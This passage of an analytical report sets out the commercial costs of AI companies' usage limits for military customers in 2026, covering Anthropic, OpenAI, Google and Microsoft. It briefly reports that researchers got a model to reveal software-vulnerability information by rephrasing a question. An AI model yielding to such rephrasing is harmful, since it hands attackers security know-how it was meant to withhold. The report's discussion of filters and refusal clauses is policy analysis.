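| July to September | $17.0 billion | about 47% |

The second- and third-quarter figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. I calculated the first-quarter figure by subtracting the second-quarter figure from the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of the year, reported in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

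Investors also kept backing Anthropic. In February, shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion (Miller, *Navigating Challenges*, 2026). In May, while the Pentagon's exclusion was still in force, it raised another $65 billion at $965 billion. By the autumn it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Rao's warning about investors looks wrong in hindsight, at least for a company growing this fast.

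Anthropic's valuation rose more slowly than its run-rate revenue, so the multiple fell from about 27 in February to about 21 in May. Investors may have paid a lower multiple because of political risk, but they usually do so as a company gets bigger, and two funding rounds are too few to separate the two explanations.

#### The $5 billion in lifetime revenue

Rao also wrote in his declaration that Anthropic's revenue since it began selling its models had exceeded $5 billion. Critics said this contradicted the company's claim, made at about the same time, of $14 billion in run-rate revenue.

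Lifetime revenue is everything a company has earned since it was founded. Run-rate revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a run rate of $14 billion means that Anthropic was earning about $1.2 billion a month in February. A company could report that run rate after a single good month, even if its lifetime revenue was not much above $1.2 billion.

Figures published since then make it possible to check Rao's statement. Anthropic had $2.55 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). Revenue averaged about $460 million a month in the third quarter of that year, and an annual run-rate of $9 billion implies about $750 million in December. If monthly revenue rose steadily in between, the last quarter added about $2 billion. January and February 2026 would have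 added roughly another $2 billion, bringing the total to nearly $7 billion over fourteen months, not counting earlier years.

So "exceeding $5 billion" was true and rather conservative, perhaps because Rao used accounts that stopped a month or two earlier. Separately, Futurum Group pointed out that Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes it look larger beside rivals that report net. Gross revenue includes everything the customer pays, even any share that goes to a partner such as a cloud provider. This matters for comparisons with OpenAI, but it does not explain the gap between lifetime and run-rate revenue.

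#### The contract beside a quarter's revenue

The two-year Pentagon agreement's $200 million ceiling averages $25 million a quarter, which would have been 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company was bringing in $200 million in revenue about every 26 hours that quarter. According to Nolan, price cuts and contractual discounts alone took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

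The contract was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. In the third quarter of 2025, $25 million would have been 1.8% of revenue. The company then grew twelvefold while the contract stayed the same size, and the usage limits did not cause that growth. A board that had to decide in February could not know that the revenue at stake would be a negligible share of the total by September.

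Anthropic had already given up more money than this for policy reasons. It said it had forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is about the size of Rao's smaller estimate.

### Was the dispute cheap?

Based on these numbers, keeping the two usage limits probably cost Anthropic almost nothing on the contract itself, but there are several problems with extending that conclusion to the whole dispute.

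The most serious limitation of the later revenue figures is that the broad ban barely took effect. Rao's larger estimate assumed the government's actions would stand. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity lasted 27 days before an injunction blocked it, and the government's own lawyer had disowned it in court two days before the injunction. After that, a nervous customer's lawyers could point to a court order. The figures therefore cannot show that Rao was wrong about the broad reading, though they do show that a vendor that quickly wins an injunction can avoid most of the damage. But another company might draw a less sympathetic judge.

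Growth also hides lost revenue. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been $17.5 billion without the dispute, the dispute cost it half a billion dollars in a quarter when it still reported very strong results. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, and a customer on such terms can cut its spending without cancelling anything or giving a reason. Growth did slow in the third quarter, but the evidence points to causes other than the dispute. Besides the price cuts, Mowshowitz blamed a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals' and complaints about how long the company retained data. The quarter's operating loss of more than $500 million came mainly from expensive computing bought at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

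A better reason to think the net loss was small is that computing capacity was scarce. In 2026 Anthropic had more demand than it could comfortably serve, and at times it asked cloud companies for more capacity than they were willing to supply. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on hardware at short notice, paying more than it does for the capacity it normally books 12 to 18 months ahead (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). When a company in this position loses a customer, it can sell the freed capacity to another customer or buy less at short notice.

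This argument applies well to the bank that paused a deal but less well to the Pentagon. The Pentagon and its contractors run Claude on their own systems or through cloud providers, and Anthropic only supplies the model, so losing that customer frees up little capacity to sell elsewhere. The argument also fails once computing becomes plentiful. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, most of it for computing and infrastructure, so in a few years it may need every customer it can get.

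Publicity from the dispute probably helped Anthropic a little with consumers, as Claude rose to the top of the App Store during the boycott of ChatGPT. Some companies may also have liked a vendor that stood by its terms. But publicity is unlikely to account for much of Anthropic's growth from $4.7 billion to $17 billion a quarter, because large businesses drove most of it. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over the previous year, and about 250 of them had spent at least $10 million. Companies spending that much presumably care more about whether Claude writes good code than about the dispute with the Pentagon.

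Anthropic's experience is also a poor guide for most other companies. A firm with $200 million in annual revenue, half of it from the Pentagon, would immediately lose half its income if the Pentagon stopped buying, and it might not be able to cut its payroll and computing contracts fast enough to survive. Much of the other half would probably come from defence contractors. Its investors would have no rapid commercial growth to reassure them, so the spiral that Rao feared could easily begin. Even a large company can be exposed. SpaceX told prospective shareholders that good relations with federal agencies were critical to its business.

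For such a firm, the same usage limits could put its survival at risk. Its directors might still reasonably keep them, but they could not cite Anthropic's revenue as evidence that doing so is safe.

### The June export restrictions

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also imposed export restrictions that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied. Commerce later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

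According to media accounts that Roytburg summarises, a security problem triggered the restrictions. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and they took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competing models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter arguing that any model able to write secure code will have this capability.

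The Pentagon dispute may have made officials less willing to let Anthropic fix the problem quietly, but the published accounts offer no direct evidence of that and give a separate reason for the restrictions. Roytburg treats the restrictions as another episode in one long feud and notes that Hegseth used the occasion to say that throwing Anthropic out had been the right move. Anthropic's prospectus also listed the two events together as examples of government actions that could hurt its business. None of this shows that one caused the other, because Hegseth was commenting on another department's decision and a prospectus doesn't have to explain what caused the risks it lists.

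The export restrictions affected far more customers than the loss of the Pentagon contract, which involved one buyer and was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The restrictions took two models away from every customer at once, including hospitals and software companies that had never dealt with the military. Anthropic was earning about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the two models accounted for a tenth of that, and customers bought nothing in their place, Anthropic would have lost a full year of average Pentagon revenue in about eight days. The true loss was probably smaller, since many customers could have used an older Claude model while they waited, and revenue still more than doubled that quarter.

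The harm to the company's reputation for reliability may last longer. Businesses that build software on a model need to know that it will stay available, and foreign customers learned in June that the US government could cut off their access. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought some of these customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries, although he saw no real European alternative. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

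Anthropic could have ended the contract dispute at any time before the deadline by giving up its two usage limits. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that doing so would have prevented the export restrictions, which concerned what the models could do and who had access to them. An AI company that accepts every term the Pentagon asks for still faces the risk of export restrictions, and its investors have to allow for it.

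## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement: what accepting broader terms gained and cost

OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, the same day Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI already had a 2025 prototype contract with the Pentagon. On 9 February, it had also announced a custom ChatGPT for the department's internal AI platform, which serves 3 million civilian and military staff (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). The company said it had stayed out of classified work before the 27 February agreement because its safeguards were not ready.

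OpenAI published part of the new contract the next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to the limits Anthropic had just been punished for keeping. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and opposed the designation.

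### What the contract allowed

The main clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. Most of the restrictions that follow repeat or refer to existing rules. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". When handling private information in intelligence work, the Pentagon must follow the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and several surveillance laws and directives.

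OpenAI's red line on weapons is broader than this clause, which forbids autonomous use only where another rule already requires a human. The main such rule is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth. If the Pentagon decided that very little human judgment was appropriate for some weapon, the clause alone would probably not stop it.

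OpenAI relies on technical safeguards to cover the difference. It provides its models only through the cloud, behind filters that it runs and can update, and keeps security-cleared engineers and researchers involved. It will not install models on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a device. The argument is good when applied to a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam, but weaker for a weapon that stays connected, or for software in a data centre that chooses targets and sends them elsewhere.

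Still, OpenAI has a point when it says these limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual, whereas OpenAI says it can use its filters to check for itself whether the Pentagon crosses a red line, and could then terminate the contract.

The Pentagon's acceptance of this arrangement is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, yet OpenAI openly kept control of filters on a live system. The department may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-purposes term. If so, the department's main concern was who has the final say rather than whether a vendor could interfere.

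### The revision of 2 March

Critics quickly found a gap in the surveillance terms. The original contract restricted only "private information", so it did not cover location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government can buy from data brokers, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Michael to rework the contract. He told staff on 2 March that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

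The new language forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The two sides had agreed on the wording but not formally signed it when Axios reported on it.

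| Use | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms, 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans using purchased data | Forbidden | No explicit ban | Forbidden if deliberate |
| A weapon that picks and strikes a target by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control; no models on edge devices | Unchanged |
| Work for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | No explicit ban | Needs a new agreement |

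OpenAI ended up with a stricter rule on intelligence agencies than Anthropic's. The revision also shows that the Pentagon would accept a fairly specific restriction on surveillance from a vendor it wanted to keep. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and blamed the failure of Anthropic's talks on the company's "personal vendettas".

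The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for unintended surveillance of Americans. An analyst who searches a large dataset for foreign targets may collect a great deal of information about Americans without intending to. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI agreements permit such incidental surveillance.

### Why "lawful use plus safeguards" is different from a prohibition

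An agency might want to use a model to analyse the movements of a million Americans, using location data it bought legally. If the vendor's contract forbids mass surveillance, the agency can't do this unless the vendor agrees to change the contract, even if government lawyers approve the project. If the contract allows all lawful purposes, whether the project is allowed depends on those lawyers, and their answer can change when Congress passes a law or a new administration reinterprets an existing one.

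OpenAI says its contract avoids this problem because it refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Fortune, only partly agreed. He said the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. But he said the department can change its own policies whenever it wants, and the published language does not require it to keep following the current ones forever.

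The contract's wording supports his caution. It cites the 2023 version of the weapons directive by date, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Other parts of the contract might settle the matter, but OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing all of it because the system is classified. The San Antonio Observer reported that Brian McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety, called the March revision a step in the right direction but also wanted to see the full contract before judging it.

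Defenders of the agreement think the difference matters little in practice. They argue that the law already heavily restricts domestic surveillance by the military, that elected officials should decide the rest, and that a filter blocking bad requests is better than a prohibition nobody can monitor. Warren objects that the law permits too much. She thinks a lawful-use standard leaves "the door wide open to gross violations of domestic civil liberties" and to civilian harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's original contract worked well for everyone, called "all lawful use" "highly unusual language" in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

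Both sides are right about different uses. A vendor's prohibition adds little where the law already clearly forbids a use, except that another party might notice a violation. It adds much more where the law barely restricts the use, as with autonomous weapons. OpenAI's March revision closed much of the gap on surveillance, on paper, by adding what is effectively a usage limit. For weapons, OpenAI still depends mainly on Pentagon policy and its own technical safeguards.

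### The disputed clause on refusals

Those safeguards work only if OpenAI is allowed to let them block requests. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published a document that Biddle's news outlet, The Intercept, had obtained through a lawsuit. In it, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This clause appears in an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version.

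OpenAI denies this, saying that the document was an earlier draft, that it rejected the language, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released files was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI.

The evidence doesn't settle who is right. The document predates the classified agreement by three weeks, so it can't show what OpenAI accepted on 27 February, but it does show that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. OpenAI can expect the request again. If a contract included a clause limiting refusals, every filter that blocked a lawful request would count against the vendor's performance, and the sales team would have a reason to ask for weaker filters.

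### What OpenAI gained

The 2025 prototype contract is worth up to $200 million over two years, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. OpenAI announced the classified agreement without stating its value, so it is unclear how much new money came with it.

The agreement's larger value was probably the opportunity to replace Claude, which is how the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the deal's purpose in classified environments. The Pentagon later moved most of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, although several suppliers could have picked up that work. The potential market is large. Warren quotes Pentagon figures showing that more than 1.3 million of its employees had used the department's AI tools by May, but that count covers all the tools and doesn't measure revenue.

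OpenAI had this opportunity to itself only briefly, if at all. Elon Musk's xAI had reached its own deal for classified systems days earlier, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. The Pentagon did not approve ChatGPT for unclassified work until 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That was almost seven months after OpenAI announced the product.

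### What the agreement cost

Consumers reacted within a day. The best figures come from the app-data company Sensor Tower, in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. They are estimates for the US unless stated otherwise:

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Up 295% on the previous day | 28 February |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average | Up 200% on the previous 30 days | 28 February to 3 March |
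| ChatGPT downloads | Down 13%, then another 5% | 28 February and 1 March |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | Up 775% on the previous day | 28 February |
| ChatGPT daily users | Down 2% on the previous week | 1 March |
| ChatGPT daily users, worldwide | Up 3% on the previous day | 2 March |
| Claude downloads | Up 37%, then another 51% | 27 and 28 February |

The most dramatic figures are poor measures of the money at stake. Uninstalls nearly quadrupled in a day, but Lee does not say how many there were, so the total may still have been a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. An angry user can post a one-star review without giving anything up. Downloads fell over the weekend, but they had jumped 14% on the Friday, so by Sunday they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. Daily users fell 13% on the Saturday, but some of that may be the usual weekend drop, and the 2% decline over the week is a better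 guide.

Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time on 2 March. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memories, which may also have helped. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%. The same event could therefore greatly expand Anthropic's consumer business while barely affecting OpenAI's.

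Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, four days after the backlash began, when uninstalls were still rising, so it is unclear whether people who deleted the app stayed away. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so OpenAI would need to lose about 417,000 of them for a full year to offset $100 million, the average annual ceiling of the prototype contract. The app data don't rule out a loss of that size, but the small drop in daily users gives little reason to assume one.

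There is less evidence about the effect on staff. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed the letter backing Anthropic, but investors would learn much more from a count of researchers who left over the agreement. Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X and then apologised to employees for the rush. OpenAI had to reopen a contract it had announced three days earlier. A few more days of negotiation might have avoided some of this, since the March revision fixed a problem that outsiders spotted almost immediately.

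### The terms for other vendors

On 1 May, in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The companies may supply their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon had published almost nothing else about the terms by July, when Warren asked for the full contracts. She wanted to know whether all eight companies had accepted identical language, whether any had received terms the Pentagon refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

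Because the Pentagon has eight suppliers, each has less bargaining power. Warren cited reports that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Reflection, a startup, particularly challenges OpenAI's approach because it makes open-source models, according to DW. A developer cannot enforce its own filter on a model that a customer can run on its own computers.

Civilian agencies came close to adopting a stricter rule than the Pentagon's. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its contract clause, would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it did not require vendors to retrain their models. A vendor could therefore have kept refusals trained into the model but might have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its usage policy, the kind of safeguard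 OpenAI relied on at the Pentagon.

GSA dropped this ban on refusals and the broad licence in June, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted. The June draft also limited the government to the product's commercially available features. Will's account of the final clause does not mention the ban or the broad licence returning. The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies, but without the ban on refusals, an ordinary usage limit is less likely to conflict with it.

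For now, the clause is a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and GSA planned to include it in its central catalogue on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking with public comment will follow, so the terms could change again. The clause does not replace Hegseth's January instruction to put "any lawful use" language in Pentagon contracts.

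Some of the remaining uncertainty concerns the model's output. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may now suspend their use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor, as Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version still left some room for political pressure, though less than the earlier drafts.

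### What a board can still decide

A board can still decline military work, or accept unclassified work and refuse the rest. If it wants the Pentagon as a customer, it will probably have to accept some form of lawful-use language, but OpenAI's experience suggests that many of the surrounding terms are negotiable. OpenAI obtained a specific restriction on surveillance, kept intelligence agencies out of the agreement, and chose how to deliver its models. A vendor with less to offer might get none of these terms. OpenAI also negotiated when the Pentagon badly needed a replacement for Claude, and the next vendor will have less leverage because the Pentagon now has eight suppliers under contract.

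Directors should look closely at who controls the filters, because a company that allows all lawful uses of its models relies on those filters for much of its protection. They should ask whether the customer can demand fewer refusals, who resolves disputes over blocked requests, and whether the company would terminate the contract after a violation. They should also compare the company's public promises with the contract. OpenAI told the public it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models to power autonomous weapons, but the published clause forbids this only where another rule requires human control. If the technical safeguards failed, customers and investors would judge the company by the broader promise.

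## Google and Microsoft: limits on military customers adopted, dropped and enforced

Losing a contract like Anthropic's could not threaten companies as big as Google and Microsoft. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, and Microsoft had about $282 billion in the year to June 2025. A contract worth $100 million a year is about 0.03% of Alphabet's revenue and 0.04% of Microsoft's. Even so, both companies have argued with their employees about military customers for years. Google adopted a ban on weapons work in 2018 and dropped it in 2025. Microsoft kept a ban on mass surveillance and in 2025 enforced it against a military that was already using its cloud.

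### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described how Google's managers at first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it. News outlets reported at the time that executives had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, while leaked emails showed the sales team expected as much as $250 million a year eventually. As with Anthropic, most of the money Google gave up was from business it hoped to win later.

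Google then published its AI principles, in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion to run much of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The second reason suggests that Google might have lost anyway, so $10 billion is a very poor estimate of what the principles cost. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. Google later won a place on the replacement, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon,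 Microsoft and Oracle. Withdrawing from JEDI therefore seems to have cost Google very little.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, through which some military users accessed Claude. The protest made Google's managers more careful about their staff. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise.

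### How Google returned to weapons work

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that Google said it was committed to AI "that protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". Google also argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. Hegseth later made a similar argument, that military AI is a race. OpenAI had loosened its own ban on military use about a year before Google's change.

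Google had military customers even while its pledge was in force. Since 2021, Google and Amazon have shared a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to Israel's government, including its military.

Five months after dropping the pledge, Google signed one of the Pentagon's four prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents that commit the companies to building AI tools to "improve military advantage", with intended uses ranging from "warfighting" and intelligence to logistics. Signing would have been awkward for Google with the 2018 pledge still on its website. But Google may not have needed to drop the whole pledge to win the work, since Anthropic signed the same type of contract and kept its two limits.

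In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini models. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users by June, up from 80,000 at launch. The word "daily" is doubtful, because a month earlier the Pentagon had counted only about 1.3 million employees who had ever used its AI tools. Still, Google had a long head start, because ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join the platform until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). How much Google earns from these users is unclear.

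Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* attributes this to Bloomberg. The company gave up a chance at prize money, which is much easier than cancelling a contract.

#### The classified agreement of April 2026

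On 27 April Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The amendment includes API access, which lets the Pentagon connect its own software to the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It is unclear how much money the amendment adds to the contract. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

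The first press reports said the agreement contained no exceptions for surveillance or weapons. Nolan later described wording under which Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Experts told her that this language does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, found some contractual protection against surveillance in OpenAI's agreement but none in Google's. He also said that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it controls its own filters, though Bullock warned that unpublished parts of its contract might undermine its assurances. On the available evidence, Google has neither a binding prohibition nor the right to keep a filter the government objects to, so it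 is hard to see how it could enforce any limit.

The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that more than 560 employees had published a letter against such a deal on the day Google signed it. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, far fewer than the Maven petition. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, called the terms "shameful". One Google director left in June and accused management of having lost its moral compass, according to Collins's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026). Two more researchers left in October, and the BBC reported that others had gone or were preparing to go, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. Google can absorb a handful of departures, although losing senior researchers could do disproportionate harm.

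A protest worked in 2018, but another failed in 2026. Laura Nolan attributes the difference to layoffs and cost-cutting, which have left employees with less leverage. An unnamed DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google never clearly announced it internally.

Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose little else. By April 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for turning down the same term, and Google had a large cloud and office-software business with the government to protect. Because its main rivals had already accepted the term, Google could also reasonably expect the Pentagon to manage without it.

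### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute concerned an existing customer. In August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The reporters relied on leaked company documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

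Microsoft said that it had not known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on any data storage or processing. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found seven weeks later.

In May 2025, after complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services. The ministry remained a customer for other services, including cybersecurity.

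Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Anthropic made much the same argument to the Pentagon five months later. Microsoft risked less by making it, because the customer it cut off was a foreign ministry that could not exclude it from American procurement. In January 2026 the US Air Force gave Microsoft a $170 million cloud contract without competitive bidding, according to Parameter's *U.S. Air Force Awards $170 Million Cloud Services Contract*.

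### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft's first review missed the surveillance partly because the company knew so little about what its customer was doing. Its statements describe roughly the following:

| Where the ministry kept its data or ran its software | What Microsoft could see |
|---|---|
| The ministry's own servers and devices | Nothing about how it used Microsoft's software |
| Government clouds run by other companies | Nothing |
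| Azure, from Microsoft's business records | How much storage the ministry used and where, which AI services it used, payments, and its own staff's messages |
| Azure, the contents of the files | Nothing, because Microsoft had promised customers that it would not look |

Business records are weak evidence of a breach. The leaked documents suggested that Israel's military kept 11,500 terabytes on Azure in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. But a storage bill does not show whether files are phone calls, satellite images or payroll backups, so Microsoft needed somebody who knew what they contained. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose outside sources "had information we could not access". In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a faith-based group that campaigns on corporate responsibility, objected that a newspaper had found the misuse when Microsoft's own human-rights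 checks had not.

That criticism is fair, but Microsoft had a good reason not to read the files. Banks and hospitals store confidential data on Azure because they trust Microsoft not to look at it. If the company searched one customer's files to enforce its usage policy, other customers would wonder whether it would search theirs too, and they bring in far more money than Unit 8200 does.

Some of Microsoft's employees may have known more than its headquarters. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of room for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. Headquarters later investigated whether its Israeli managers had been fully open about the ministry's use of Azure, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Employees who hold another government's security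 clearance may also be legally barred from telling their employer what they learn. In its final report, released on 4 June 2026, Microsoft promised closer oversight of such clearances, more thorough reviews before it signs national-security contracts, and a channel for anonymous complaints.

An AI company that runs its own model can detect violations more easily than a cloud storage company can, because a classifier can screen each request without an employee reading it. But the customer has to let the company keep the filter, and Google's classified agreement apparently doesn't require the Pentagon to do so. In 2025 Microsoft in effect relied on people telling journalists about violations. A vendor that promises to enforce a usage limit should be able to explain how it would find out about a violation.

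### What the cut-off cost

Internal Microsoft documents from 2023 forecast that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the total were $500 million, the average would be $100 million a year, about the same as the Pentagon's prototype contracts at their ceiling. Azure's revenue was growing by about 40% a year, so losing that much revenue would not be visible in its results.

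Microsoft has probably lost other Israeli business too. Globes reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as office software. The ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one. The cut-off does not explain all of this, because Microsoft lost the Nimbus contract in 2021 and ministries had been moving to the winners since then. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) treats the cut-off as one of several setbacks for the company in Israel.

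The decision caused more trouble among staff in Israel than in the US. Protesters had occupied Smith's office a month before the cut-off, and Microsoft fired two of the employees involved. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers left. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* linked these departures directly to the headquarters investigation.

Neither company's share price can be used to measure what any of these decisions cost. Microsoft was worth more than $3 trillion in September 2025, so an ordinary daily move of 1% changed its value by over $30 billion, at least 60 times the $500 million. Google's decisions involved similarly small sums, so any effect on its share price would also be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily moves.

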